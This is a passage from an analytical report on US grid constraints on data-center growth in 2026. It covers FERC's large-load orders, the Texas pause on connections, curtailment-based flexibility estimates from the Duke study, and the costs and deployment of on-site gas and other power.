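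Utilities can also carry more power on existing lines by hanging higher-capacity conductors on the same towers, or by using weather sensors to allow more current on cool, windy days. Neither needs a new route through people's land, and getting one is often the slowest step in building a line. But the sensors help least on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often near its peak.

### What FERC ordered in June 2026

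In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large loads. His proposal covered loads above 20 MW and would have charged those customers directly for the grid upgrades they cause. On 18 June 2026, FERC instead sent separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates, telling each to justify its current rules or propose better ones within 60 days. FERC set the large-load threshold at 50 MW and counted only new commercial or industrial customers that connect above 69 kV, according to Bracewell (2026).

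FERC listed five subjects for reform:

- quicker applications and studies;
- protection for other customers against paying for large loads' upgrades;
- rules for data centers beside power plants;
- new services for customers that can limit their use of the grid;
- studies that consider a large load and a nearby plant together.

FERC gave grid operators 30 days to report how they would secure enough generation. It suggested that load studies take 60 to 90 days, according to RMI's *Understanding FERC's Large Load Orders* (2026). It also suggested deposits and disclosure rules to discourage utilities from submitting duplicate requests for the same customer.

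FERC declined to write a single national rule or to require that large loads everywhere pay directly for their upgrades. The orders don't cover Texas, where FERC lacks jurisdiction, or the parts of the Southeast and West that have no grid operator. Those parts include Georgia, Arizona and Utah, where developers are proposing many data centers, according to Bracewell.

The division of authority between FERC and the states is a large part of the reason. Van Ness Feldman's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026) reports that FERC claims exclusive control over transmission service for large loads, including the studies and the upgrade costs that enter transmission rates. But a national rule on how utilities treat their own retail customers would probably have drawn lawsuits from states.

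The orders themselves didn't change any operator's rules (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, 2026). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

#### How the operators answered

FERC let operators ask for up to 90 more days, and they submitted their main proposals in November. The table draws on Holland & Knight's summary.

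| Grid operator | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| PJM | Study large loads and new plants together in 12 months |
| SPP | Keep its existing large-load process, and charge customers for upgrades above a cap |
| MISO | Standard contracts to recover upgrade costs, with a public record of those costs |
| NYISO (New York) | New procedures for loads of 50 MW or more, with firm and non-firm service |
| CAISO (California) | Leave local utilities in charge, and add an interim flexible connection |
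| ISO New England | Require customers that want firm service to bring new power supply |

Most of these proposals address who pays for grid upgrades at least as much as how quickly data centers can connect. SPP, for example, would spread at most $25 million of upgrade costs per connection point across its region. If a 1 GW data center needed $200 million of upgrades, its developer would pay the other $175 million. That is about half a percent of the cost of building such a campus, so the rule would protect other customers without discouraging a serious developer.

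New England's proposal comes closest to making new power supply a legal limit on data center growth. A data center there could get firm service only if it also added supply, so firm load could grow no faster than developers found new power for it. But the region has seen much less data center development than PJM or Texas, so the national effect would be small.

PJM's proposal is the most ambitious on speed. The combined study would take one year instead of two, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). PJM would also move financial requirements earlier to deter speculative projects. The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times* reports that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that combining the studies could complicate the process and lengthen delays. The concern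 is reasonable because a single withdrawal has often forced PJM to redo other projects' studies.

The change would have little effect on load before 2030. PJM expects to open the first application window in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). A 12-month study would end in late 2028, and a site that then needed three years for equipment and construction would connect in late 2031.

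Faster studies would also shorten the wait only partly. If Dominion's engineering study took 60 to 90 days instead of 9 to 12 months, the wait of about four years would shrink by 6 to 10 months. The new interim services could save more time by letting a data center connect before the upgrades are complete if it agrees to cut its power use when lines are full.

The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive think FERC's approach probably won't work, according to Mondaq's *"Large Loads"—Meaning Data Centers—Won't Wait* (2026). They argue that grid operators have their own interests at stake, and that rules designed for ordinary public service don't suit an industry so new, large and risky. The November filings are some evidence against their view, since all six operators proposed something within five months, but FERC had not ruled on most of the proposals by early December.

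### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero and halting approvals for data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power.

In the audit, the state asks developers about power use and generation, as well as tax breaks, water use, cooling, ownership and effects on local communities, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. Abbott said some data centers had ignored an earlier state survey of their water and power use, and he wanted any project that failed the audit kept off the grid. His order could delay about 300 large data centers but didn't cover many other projects, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*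 (2026).

On 21 September, Abbott added a second freeze, telling the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers until ERCOT finished the audit. The order set no end date (National Law Review, 2026) and lasted eight weeks. The governor's office told the regulator on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again.

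Some reports treated this as the end of the whole freeze, but the grid pause seems to have continued. According to National Law Review, as of 28 November ERCOT had given no public notice, and the utility commission had issued no order, lifting the pause. A developer could therefore get a permit to build without permission to connect to the grid.

ERCOT must file two reports by 10 December, one about which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and one about community impacts. The utility commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. By 3 December, 95 percent of the audited projects had responded, but only six had agreed to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*.

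The restrictions may continue after the audit ends. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a data center moratorium when she takes office, and legislators have filed several bills to restrict the industry before the session that opens on 12 January 2027. Abbott, a Republican, and Hinojosa, a Democrat, have both supported restrictions. The utility commission's staff has also proposed a standard connection contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and let ERCOT give some of a customer's transmission capacity to others in certain circumstances.

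#### What the pause may have cost

In August, after Abbott's announcement, EIA cut its forecast of 2027 load growth in Texas from 14 percent to 6 percent, according to Infobae (2026), which cites Reuters. ERCOT's customers use roughly 500 TWh a year, so the eight-point cut amounts to about 40 TWh, or an average of 4.5 gigawatts. That is well over half of the growth EIA now expects nationwide in 2027.

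The pause may not explain the whole cut. EIA also lowered its 2026 forecast for Texas because large loads were connecting more slowly than it had assumed, and its earlier 2027 forecast may have been too high for the same reason. Even 6 percent growth would add more than 3 average gigawatts in Texas in a year, which suggests that EIA expects existing sites to keep filling or the pause to end fairly soon.

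The direct effect so far is smaller. The 17 large sites that had been due to start drawing power by the end of 2026 would take five years to reach their combined 6.6 GW, so a delay of several months holds back only a fraction of that in 2026.

### Local opposition

County and city governments can block a data center before it reaches a connection study. In October 2026, Amazon dropped a plan for four data center buildings in Loudoun County after residents objected, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which draws on a Washington Post report. Amazon had paid $427 million for the 122-acre campus earlier that year. It agreed never to build data centers there and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing.

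This happened in Loudoun County, where roughly 233 data center buildings brought in about $1.2 billion of property tax in fiscal 2026, around 39 percent of the county budget. Tax revenue evidently doesn't guarantee local consent, although one abandoned site is a small loss compared with the buildings already there.

Some local governments have gone further and temporarily banned new projects. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition, along with shortages of equipment and skilled labor, as a threat even to projects backed by large technology companies. President Trump has urged developers to pay nearby residents a "dividend" to win their support. Developers could easily afford it, but Amazon's money ended its conflict with the county without getting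 it permission to build.

### Whether a refusal is a ceiling

A transformer shortage affects every region at once, and no official can end it by order. Governor Abbott, by contrast, stopped Texas connections in a day and could have restarted them as quickly. The argument for a ceiling on data-center growth depends on predicting how much supply the country will connect. Restrictions that officials can impose or lift this quickly fit poorly into that argument because they don't set a steady yearly rate.

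A short pause in connections also does less lasting damage than an equipment shortage of the same length. Suppose a grid can connect 3 GW of data centers a year and officials stop connections for four months. The grid connects 1 GW less that year. If crews keep building substations during the pause, that 1 GW can connect soon afterward. If a transformer shortage causes the delay instead, no extra sites are ready to connect when the transformers arrive. But developers and lenders won't keep paying for equipment at sites that may never connect, so a long pause eventually reduces what they build.

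A developer refused permission in one place can build elsewhere, but that doesn't help with a worldwide equipment shortage. Moving is also slow, because a new site needs its own study, substation and equipment order, which takes about four years under Dominion's process. A company that loses a nearly finished site to a moratorium may therefore lose as much time as one that has to wait for a new line.

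A physical limit on the grid also usually leads to a refusal. Utilities give a data center a later connection date or less power rather than connect it and let the lines overheat. One way to distinguish a physical limit from other reasons for refusal is to consider whether more lines and plants would end the refusal. In Loudoun in 2022 they would have, since Dominion was short of transmission. They wouldn't have saved Amazon's project there, because residents opposed the buildings themselves. Texas has both kinds of reason, since its officials worry about the grid and electricity bills but also about water and tax breaks.

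States have more freedom to refuse data centers than grid operators do. FERC, for example, rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan. A halt in one state mostly sends new projects to other states, but developers would find it much harder to avoid halts in several large markets at once. Officials in Virginia and Texas, the two largest US data center markets, blocked or delayed projects in 2026.

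## Spare capacity on the existing grid and data centers that can cut demand

The existing grid has room for more load in most hours of the year, so yearly additions understate how fast AI load can grow. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the country could serve 98 GW of new load if that load gave up 0.5% of its yearly energy during the hours of highest demand. That is more than five years of data center growth at the rate utilities forecast. The usable amount is probably well below 98 GW because local power lines and fuel supplies are limited. Few data centers have agreed to cut their demand so far.

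### How much capacity sits idle

The United States used 4,216 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average of 481 GW. Demand in the Lower 48 states reached a record 759 GW on 29 July of that year, according to EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025). Average demand was therefore about 63 percent of the peak, a gap of 278 GW. A heat wave in early July 2026 brought demand close to the record again, according to Storrow's *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* (2026).

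The gap between average and peak demand is large even in the busiest weeks. US power output set a weekly record of 100,996 gigawatt-hours in the week ending 4 July 2026, according to Edison Electric Institute's *America's Electric Grid Delivered Record-Breaking Output as Heat Dome Blanketed the Nation* (2026). That averages 601 GW, which is 158 GW below the record for a single hour. Texas demand peaked at 91.1 GW at 6 p.m. on 22 July 2026 but averaged 74.5 GW in the state's record week a month later, according to EIA (2026).

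A data center that stops drawing power whenever other customers need all of the grid's capacity doesn't add to peak demand. It needs energy but no new accredited capacity, so the ceiling argument's formula doesn't apply to it.

Some of the idle capacity isn't available, though. Solar panels can't run at night, and owners of other plants use the mild months for maintenance. In October 2026, unusually warm weather reached PJM while many plants and lines were out for planned work. PJM recalled some of the plants, and the Department of Energy issued an emergency order for 13 to 16 October, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. So a grid can run short even in a month when demand is normally far below its summer peak.

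### The Duke study

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much new load could be added without exceeding past peaks in demand. It used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 balancing authorities, the bodies that match supply and demand in each area. These are the seven US grid operators and 15 utilities and power agencies in the Southeast and West. Together, the 22 serve 95 percent of the country's summer peak demand.

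For each region, the researchers treated the highest summer and winter demand in those nine years as the most the system could serve in each season. They then added a constant new load to every hour. If existing demand in an hour is D, the new load is N and the seasonal limit is L, the new load has to cut its demand by D + N − L whenever that is positive. On a grid with a limit of 100 GW and 10 GW of new load, an hour with 94 GW of existing demand would require a cut of 4 GW, and an hour with 88 GW would require none.

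The share of its energy that the new load loses in a year is the sum of that year's cuts divided by N × 8,760 hours. The researchers searched for the values of N at which this share averaged 0.25 percent, 0.5 percent and so on over the nine years.

| Share of the new load's energy lost | New load that fits | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
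| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 0.5 percent loss over a year equals 44 hours of complete shutdown, but the cuts spread over 177 hours because most are partial. In 88 percent of those hours, the new load keeps at least half its power.

At the 0.5 percent level, PJM has room for 17.8 GW, MISO for 14.8 GW, ERCOT for 10.0 GW, SPP for 9.7 GW and Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, for 7.7 GW. Regions with short, sharp peaks have the most room relative to their size. California has less, because its demand stays closer to the peak throughout its busiest season.

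#### What the estimate leaves out

The study doesn't model power lines. A region with 18 GW of room can contain a suburb with room for 0.4 GW, and a data center there would have to wait for a new line or cut its power use far more often. Norris and colleagues say their results are not an accurate estimate of the load that can be added.

The method also leaves out fuel, because it uses only demand data. At 98 GW, the new load would use about 855 TWh a year, a fifth of current US consumption. Gas plants supply about 40 percent of US power and burn 36.6 billion cubic feet a day, according to CNA's *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). If existing gas plants served all the new load, they would have to generate 50 percent more power and burn at least another 18 billion cubic feet a day. The extra gas would equal three-quarters of what US industry uses, and in January much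 of it would have to come through pipelines that are already full.

The estimate also treats all other demand as fixed. If homes, factories and ordinary data centers add to the peak and nobody builds plants for them, they use up the same spare capacity. In Texas, the July 2026 peak was already 5.6 GW over the study's limit of 85.5 GW, the highest demand in the study period. ERCOT served it without trouble because developers had added a lot of solar and batteries since then, and solar supplied 32 percent of the power at that hour.

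The researchers acknowledge that a grid with a lot of solar may no longer be under the most strain when demand is highest. Their method also applies the summer limit to April, May, September and October, as if no plant shut down for maintenance, so it would have missed PJM's trouble in October 2026.

The study is cautious in one respect, because it ignores reserve margins and assumes a region can serve no more demand than it has served before. But PJM's reserves, at least, have shrunk, as the shortfall in its last auction showed.

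#### The alliance's 100 GW

In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance, which says flexible data centers could let the grid connect up to 100 GW more. Infobae's *Google y Nvidia se asocian para impulsar el uso responsable de electricidad* (2026) reports that Tyler Norris, the Duke study's lead author, chairs the alliance's board. The alliance's figure is almost the same as the study's 98 GW, but it isn't independent confirmation because the alliance's members want faster connections or sell the software.

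Google supported the launch with two further reports, which Infobae describes as road maps. The Brattle Group wrote a plan for putting FERC's recent policy on large loads into practice, and Aurora Energy Research modeled flexible data centers in Texas alongside new resources on the grid's side of the meter. The reports take the study's idea further in particular places, but a national estimate that includes transmission would be a much stronger test of the 98 GW estimate.

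### A 1 GW site that gives up 0.5 percent

Under the Duke study's averages, a 1 GW data center at the 0.5 percent curtailment level would lose 43.8 of its 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, in about 84 separate cuts, each lasting a little over two hours and averaging 250 MW. The cut would exceed half the site's draw for about 22 hours of the year. The cuts would be worse in a year with a long heat wave.

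Batteries could make up for most of the cuts in grid power. The average cut is about 0.5 gigawatt-hours, and a 500 MW battery of the kind developers now install holds about 1.85 gigawatt-hours. It could replace half of a 1 GW campus's grid power for nearly four hours, then recharge overnight. At an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour, the battery would cost around $460 million, or 1.4 percent of the cost of the campus. The owner would still need another way to handle the deepest and longest cuts.

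Backup generators could cover those, since most data centers already have enough to run the whole site. Generating all 43.8 gigawatt-hours this way would take roughly 3 million gallons of diesel a year.

The operator could also do less computing, or do it elsewhere. Emerald AI's software pauses less urgent jobs or moves them to data centers where the grid has power to spare. A training run can slow down for two hours, but a chatbot's users expect an immediate answer, so their requests have to move. Power is often available in another region. In the record week of July 2026, output was 11 percent higher than a year earlier in the Mid-Atlantic but 8 percent lower in the Rocky Mountain states, according to Edison Electric Institute. Finding idle chips at another site is harder, because a company short of computing power won't have many.

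### What data centers have done so far

The best evidence that AI computing can cut its power use on request comes from small tests. In Phoenix in 2025, Emerald AI, Oracle and Nvidia reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25 percent for three hours during a period of high electricity demand, while the most important jobs kept running at normal speed. The cluster probably drew a few hundred kilowatts, thousands of times less than a 1 GW site.

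Google has gone furthest commercially, with 1 GW of demand response (paid or contracted cuts in electricity use) in its US power agreements. It first tested the approach with the Omaha Public Power District in 2024 and signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2025. Contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy followed, according to Infobae. The 1 GW is the amount Google has agreed to cut if asked, not a measured reduction, and is about 1 percent of the spare capacity that the Duke study found.

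Crypto miners in Texas have a longer record of cutting demand. They have registered more than 750 MW of load with ERCOT, the grid operator, as a resource it can turn down under set conditions. According to Norris and colleagues, one miner at times cut its power use by 95 percent during peak demand, and in one month it earned more from payments for these cuts than from mining Bitcoin. Cutting power is easier for miners than for AI data centers because miners have no customers waiting for a response and their machines earn far less per unit of power than AI chips.

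Large Texas customers also respond to price. ERCOT divides transmission costs according to each customer's demand during the grid's peak 15 minutes in each summer month, so a customer that guesses the right afternoon and cuts back saves money all year. According to Morning Energy's *Load at Play* (2026), some large users were probably doing this when Texas set its 91.1 GW demand record in July. If so, the peak would have been higher had they not cut back.

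During the July 2026 line failure in Northern Virginia, data centers moved more than 3 GW of demand to backup power within seconds without being asked, according to Morning Energy. The event shows that data centers can leave the grid on this scale and keep running. Grid operators want them to be able to do the same with some warning, and more slowly and predictably.

A federal order in May 2026 let PJM call on large customers with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts. PJM expected less than 5.8 GW of reserves at the time. Data centers in PJM's territory cut their grid use under the order, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

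### Why so few have agreed

Occasionally cutting demand costs a data center owner much less than waiting for power. An owner who spends $33 billion on a 1 GW campus and wants the money back in five years has to earn about $750,000 an hour, so losing 44 hours a year costs $33 million. If the finished campus goes without power for a year, the owner loses $6.6 billion, 200 times as much.

Electricity prices alone would rarely give that owner a reason to shut down. On 2 July 2026, PJM's main day-ahead price averaged $479 per megawatt-hour during peak hours, a summer record, according to S&P Global (2026). Switching off 1 GW would have saved $479,000 an hour, less than the owner needed to earn from the chips in that time. Only the all-time record of $890, set during a winter storm in January, would have made a full shutdown worthwhile.

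An earlier connection is a much better incentive, but the utility has to offer it. Owners have little reason to agree to cuts if their sites will wait just as long to connect. ERCOT began an interim process in 2022 that could let flexible loads connect more megawatts, and the California utility PG&E has a pilot called Flex Connect. SPP's non-firm service and PJM's new options for data centers beside power plants are similar. Most of these programs are recent, which partly answers Ostrovsky's objection that data centers would already be flexible if flexibility were easy.

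Planners also have to trust that data centers will cut demand when asked. If PJM doesn't secure capacity for a data center and the site then refuses to cut during a shortage, other customers could lose power. Many data centers rent space to tenants under contracts that guarantee power at all hours, so the landlord can't agree to cuts without renegotiating.

#### Air permits

Federal air rules generally limit an engine with an emergency permit to 50 hours a year outside emergencies and testing, and they mostly forbid using those hours to earn money from the grid. A site could rotate its engines through the 177 hours so that each ran for only about 44, but the restriction on earning money would still apply. Cleaner engines with full permits avoid these limits but cost more. Virginia regulators considered letting data centers rely more on diesel generators during grid shortages but dropped the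 idea in 2023.

Emergency orders can set these limits aside. The October 2026 order allowed PJM to use backup generators just before the most severe level of grid emergency, and the federal government estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation, according to T&D World. That capacity would help a lot in a crisis, but such orders last days, and a developer can't plan a campus around an order the government may not issue.

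### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM tried to let large new loads connect without new supply on the condition that they cut demand during shortages. Its board decided on 27 July 2026 to ask FERC for an "Interim Resource Adequacy Service", which would cover new loads of 50 MW or more that had not secured matching capacity by 1 June 2027, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). In a shortage, these loads would have to cut their use before PJM called on the customers it already pays to cut theirs. The proposal exempted existing data centers.

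PJM proposed to pay the affected sites half the penalty rate that applies to its paid demand-response customers in a full emergency. It has no authority to switch off individual sites, so utilities and states would have had to carry out the cuts. Tom's Hardware reported that PJM also planned to stop buying capacity for new large loads that didn't bring their own, starting with the auction for 2029/2030.

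PJM's market monitor had wanted something stricter than PJM's plan. In a November 2025 complaint to FERC, it argued that large loads should wait in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them, according to RTO Insider. That rule would have limited data-center growth to what the grid could supply. PJM's plan would have let data centers grow faster than supply if they accepted the risk of power cuts. FERC rejected both proposals.

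On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected PJM's curtailment plan and the related "bring your own capacity" rules. Most large loads are retail customers, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) reported. FERC found that the plan placed obligations directly on those customers and appeared both to decide which of them would lose power and to set a retail rate through its payments. It also thought the plan seemed to discriminate against large loads. FERC did approve a registry that records the location, capacity supply and expected growth of sites of 50 MW or more.

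FERC objected mainly to who would order the power cuts. Commissioner David Rosner said data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and he asked state regulators to write rules for this, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Rosner would cut off these data centers only after PJM had used the customers it pays to reduce demand voluntarily, while PJM wanted to cut off the data centers first.

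The ruling does not affect voluntary deals, and a state such as Virginia could still decide whose power is cut first. But PJM covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., which may take years to agree on consistent rules. Until then, a new data center in PJM can connect without matching supply and without agreeing to cut its use. In the short run, this allows more AI load than the plan would have, but it makes the grid less reliable for every customer.

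### How far flexibility raises the limit

If every new data center gave up 0.5 percent of its energy at the right times, the peak growth that utilities forecast would fall from 33 GW a year to 15 GW, all of it from other customers. The estimated net additions for 2026, 10 to 18 GW, would roughly cover that. The 98 GW in the Duke study would accommodate a little over five years of data-center growth at 18 GW a year.

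Some regions would run out of spare capacity sooner. PJM's 17.8 GW would cover about three years of its forecast peak growth, and ERCOT's 10.0 GW would cover less than one year. Limits on local lines would reduce both figures.

Far fewer sites will probably take part. If 30 percent of the 18 GW, the share that Brooks and colleagues used, could drop to zero at the peak, utilities would need 28 GW of new capacity a year instead of 33, still well above what the country is adding. Flexibility at that level helps most if load grows slowly, as in EIA's slower forecast, where the same share would reduce peak growth from 13 GW to about 11 GW, near the low end of likely additions.

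The grid has a fixed amount of spare capacity below its past peaks, so each additional gigawatt of demand is harder to fit. The table shows this effect, calculated from the Duke results on the assumption that the data centers connected last make all the additional cuts.

| New flexible load | Share of its own energy it would lose |
|---|---|
| First 76 GW | 0.25% |
| Next 22 GW | 1.4% |
| Next 28 GW | 2.8% |
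| Next 89 GW | 11% |

A data center could use batteries and generators to cover a loss of 1 or 2 percent of its annual electricity, but it would need its own power plant to cover a loss of 11 percent, which is equivalent to nearly 1,000 hours of full shutdown a year.

The grid gains only a little room for flexible load each year. When ordinary demand grows and companies build enough plants to meet its peak, those plants also sit idle most of the time. The 98 GW equals about 13 percent of the regions' combined peak. At the same ratio, 15 GW of ordinary peak growth would create room for about 2 GW of flexible load if companies built enough plants to cover all of that growth. A data center that runs at full power all year and has its own matching capacity adds no room for flexible load.

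Flexibility is therefore mostly a one-time gain that developers could spread over several years. The timing matters because new gas turbines are scarcest from 2027 to 2029. A data center that connects in 2028 and agrees to cut its demand when needed, until firm capacity opens in 2032, can start operating four years sooner. When it moves to firm service, another flexible site can use the spare capacity it was using.

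## Whether on-site power plants avoid the grid limit

A data center with its own power plant can open without waiting for a grid connection, and many developers now plan to do this. By November 2026 they had announced about 127 GW of on-site plants, but only around 5 GW was operating. The extra cost of on-site power is small compared with the cost of the data center. Growth then depends on how fast developers can get engines, air permits and gas. Developers still plan to connect many of the sites to the grid later.

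### Four arrangements

The industry calls nearly all on-site power "behind-the-meter", which covers four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it avoids | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary plant until the grid arrives | The wait for lines, substations and grid supply | Full grid supply later |
| Permanent plant with grid backup | Most new grid supply and upgrades, if the backup is small or interruptible | Some grid service when the plant fails |
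| Plant beside the data center that also serves the grid | Some new lines | A grid connection for the plant, and new supply for other customers if the plant already served them |
| Islanded site | The grid entirely | Its own spare machines |

Most on-site plants are temporary, according to *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026). A temporary plant lets a data center start running without waiting for a grid connection, but the data center will still need grid supply eventually.

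Larger grid backup protects more of a data center's load but requires more grid capacity. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes a 1,000 MW data center with a 1,200 MW on-site plant. If the site keeps a firm right to import 1,000 MW, planners have to reserve almost as much grid capacity as if it had no plant. If it can import only 250 MW, it needs far less grid capacity but has to shed 750 MW of load when the whole plant fails.

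A data center beside an existing plant adds no supply. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. When the data center runs at full power, the plant has 339 MW left for everyone else. Texas has limited the harm by requiring such data centers to cut their use or switch to backup power when ERCOT instructs them to, so that the plant's full output returns to the grid within 30 minutes. The arrangement therefore works like the flexible demand described above.

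Only an islanded site, which has no grid connection, falls entirely outside the ceiling argument's calculation, because it uses neither the grid's accredited capacity nor its lines. Meta's Ohio campus, for example, was designed never to connect to the PJM grid, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

### The machines

Data center developers mostly buy smaller machines than utilities do, partly because the makers of large turbines have years of orders to fill. An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground and connected to a generator. Industrial turbines work the same way but have simpler, heavier designs. A reciprocating engine has pistons, like a car's engine. A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning the gas.

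The sizes, waits and costs in the table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The fuel cell efficiency is based on the paper's fuel-use figures, and the other efficiencies are typical values.

| Type | Size of one unit | Wait in late 2025 | Efficiency | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | about 35% | $1,500–1,800 |
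| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | about 38% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Reciprocating engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | about 43% | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | weeks to install after delivery | 49–57% | $3,000–4,000 |

Turbines have since become harder to get. Holbrook and colleagues reported in September 2026 that the first open delivery slots were after 2030. Some buyers pay others for an earlier place in line. One such deal cost 46 percent more than the original price with all charges included.

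Engines are still available sooner. In late September, the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion to take over orders for up to 1.7 GW of Caterpillar generators, with delivery expected within two years, according to National Law Review's *The Juice Is Worth the (Mechanical) Squeeze*. The price includes engineering and construction and comes to $2,000 per kW, the top of the 2025 range.

Solar panels with batteries need neither gas nor a permit for the air pollution from burning it, but they have powered data centers only on a small scale. The developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a site in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that the site had power 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, which is equivalent to about 70 hours without power a year.

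### Spare machines and the cost of power

When a plant on the grid breaks down, hundreds of others can make up the loss, but a data center that isn't connected to the grid needs its own spare generators. A common rule is to have two, so that the site still has full power if one generator breaks down while another is out for maintenance.

Keeping two spare generators is very expensive when each one is large. A site that draws up to 1 GW needs three 400 MW units, and two spares bring the total to 2 GW, twice the site's peak demand. With 50 MW turbines, the site needs 20, and two spares add only 10 percent.

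But two spares aren't enough for a site with many small machines. If each machine is out of service 5 percent of the time, a fleet of 93 engines has four to five out on average. The fourth column below shows how much capacity the site needs in order to have full power in about 99.9 percent of hours, close to the 99.93 percent that Pandey and colleagues give for the US grid. The calculation assumes that machines fail independently.

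| Type of unit | Units needed for 1 GW | Capacity with two spares | Capacity for full power 99.9% of the time | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW combined-cycle | 3 | 2,000 MW | 2,000 MW | about $130 |
| 50 MW aircraft-derived turbine | 20 | 1,100 MW | 1,250 MW | about $95 |
| 11 MW engine | 91 | 1,023 MW | 1,144 MW | about $90 |

The engines' 14 percent margin is similar to that at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where spares add 10 to 17 percent, according to Pandey and colleagues. But spare engines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so the site may also need a second pipeline or stored fuel.

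The costs are based on a site that averages 80 percent of its maximum draw, gas at $4 per million British thermal units, and yearly payments of 15 percent of the construction cost, enough to repay it over 15 years at 12 percent interest. Maintenance adds $5 to $12 per MWh. Combined-cycle units use much less fuel, but their spares cost more than the fuel they save.

On the same basis, fuel cells cost about $130 per MWh, including $20 for maintenance. Solar and batteries sized for an average December day nationally would cost more than $200 per MWh, if panels cost $1,200 per kW and batteries $250 per kWh. That excludes backup for a long winter storm. A sunny state would need fewer panels.

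US industrial customers pay roughly $85 to $90 per MWh for grid power. The estimates that make engines look competitive with that price are probably too low. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which would raise the total cost of engine power to around $130 per MWh. Their figure is higher partly because the plant must also power the cooling, and probably also because it includes batteries and electrical equipment.

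Even so, paying $45 more per MWh would cost the 1 GW site about $315 million a year, around 5 percent of the $6.6 billion that a year's delay would cost its owner. An on-site plant is therefore worth buying even if it lets the site open only a few months sooner.

AI companies have also become more willing to accept power interruptions, which reduces the need for spares. Many of Meta's own AI data centers aim for only 99 percent availability and have no backup generators, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. At 99 percent, the 1 GW site would need fewer spare engines but would lose power for up to 88 hours a year.

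### How much exists

The research firm Cleanview has the most detailed public count of planned on-site capacity. Its *Bypassing the Grid* reported 56 GW in February 2026. The firm's count rose to about 90 GW in June and, in its online tracker, to 126.6 GW at 116 plants by November.

In June, only about 2 GW of this capacity was operating, and 1.2 percent of the total, or roughly 1 GW, was under construction, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*. Another 36 percent had permits, and the rest was only announced or in early planning. By October, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*. That implies about 4 GW of each.

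Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives later Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. The operating figure is plausible, but the construction figure is hard to reconcile with the tracker, in which the five largest equipment makers had only 4.3 GW under construction combined and no other maker can have more than about 0.7 GW. The 15.8 GW may include the full capacity of plants where crews have started work on only some of the machines.

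Growth in 2026 has still beaten expectations. In June, Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year, and the total exceeded that range by October. Thomas expects 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects run late.

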